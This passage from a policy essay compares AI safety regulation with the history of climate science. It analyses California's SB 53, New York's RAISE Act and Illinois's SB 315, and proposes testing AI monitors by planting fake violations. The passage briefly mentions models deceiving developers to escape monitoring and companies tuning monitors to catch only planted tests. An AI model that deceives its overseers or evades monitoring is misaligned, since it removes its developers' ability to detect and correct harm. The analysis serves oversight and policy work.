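Bommasani and colleagues made a similar case in the California report of June 2025, which Governor Newsom requested after he vetoed an AI safety bill. They concluded from the energy industry's record that governments should listen to a company's experts but have independent people check their claims, and that simulations can be good evidence of a harm that has not happened yet. They recommended that AI companies publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the law protect whistleblowers, but they did not support or oppose any particular law. They added that AI companies may not have the same motives as oil companies.

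They overstate part of the history. They call the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive", but Exxon's range in 1982 was as wide as Charney's. They also suggest that independent assessment could have led to better decisions, but the US government already had an independent assessment, the Charney report, and still decided to wait. The record better supports the narrower lesson that what a company tells the public may differ from what its scientists tell its managers.

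Outside checks may matter more for AI than they did for climate. Any scientist with a good enough instrument could measure carbon dioxide, but only a company's staff can examine a model it has not released. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which the major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects.

### What the laws in three states require

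California's legislature cited the report when it passed SB 53 in September 2025. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

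New York and Illinois followed with similar acts. New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois audit dates and fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

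| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Large developers must publish their safety practices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
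| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York is also creating an office to oversee the developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it can write further rules. Federal opposition could weaken all three acts. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* cites President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which called for a national policy with minimal burdens on AI.

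In California, developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. This could help outsiders learn about unreleased systems, but the summaries are confidential. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule covers exaggeration, which Steffen suspects, as well as denial, which Exxon engaged in. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so prosecutors would probably need internal documents to win a case.

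SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its internal reporting rules as stronger.

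Recent incidents expose gaps in California's SB 53. Its whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so they would probably not have protected Korbak's communications with METR. Its definition of a serious incident is also narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe. An exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on how a court read that exception. Developers may therefore not have to report many small failures, which are the most useful warnings.

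Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, reduced the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030. According to an earlier analysis by the committee, the audits were meant to follow the California report's advice, and the late start would have given auditing firms time to grow. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended, while Anthropic supported it.

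The fines are too small to change a large company's plans. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If these acts change how developers behave, the cause will probably be publicity, lawsuits or employees who feel safer speaking up. California's act has been in force for less than a year and the other two have not taken effect, so there is little evidence yet that they work.

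### The lack of an agreed remedy

Governments had no cheap substitute for coal and oil in 1983, and even their alarmed advisers rarely proposed burning less. This cause of delay, the lack of a ready solution, also applies to the main danger from AI. Nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and people who worry about such systems disagree about whether to ban them, pause or slow their development, or strengthen society's defences.

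It applies less to the first steps. Yoshua Bengio, who described the evidence dilemma, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts forecasts of catastrophe, both reviewed a draft of the California report, though this doesn't mean they endorsed it. The resilient institutions that Narayanan wants would also need information about incidents. The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

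Advocates should ask for something specific enough that an official could do it. The early bans on CFC spray cans were specific in this way. A government can agree to "take the risk seriously" and do nothing, as the companies could with the 2023 statement on extinction. A better request would be that, from 2028, every large developer must let outsiders plant fake violations in its systems twice a year and publish the share that its monitors catch. The experiment by Beall and colleagues suggests that making a specific request need not damage an expert's credibility.

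A specific request has drawbacks. Opponents can calculate how much it would cost them and organise against it, and companies may tune their monitors to catch planted violations and little else. Politicians may also treat a small measure as a complete answer, even though it may do nothing by itself to reduce the danger, like the research that Revelle's panel requested in 1965. A request for measurement should therefore specify what happens if the results are bad. For example, if a company's monitors miss more than one in ten planted violations, the company could be barred from giving its agents new powers until it passes a second test. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know in advance what a failing company had to do.
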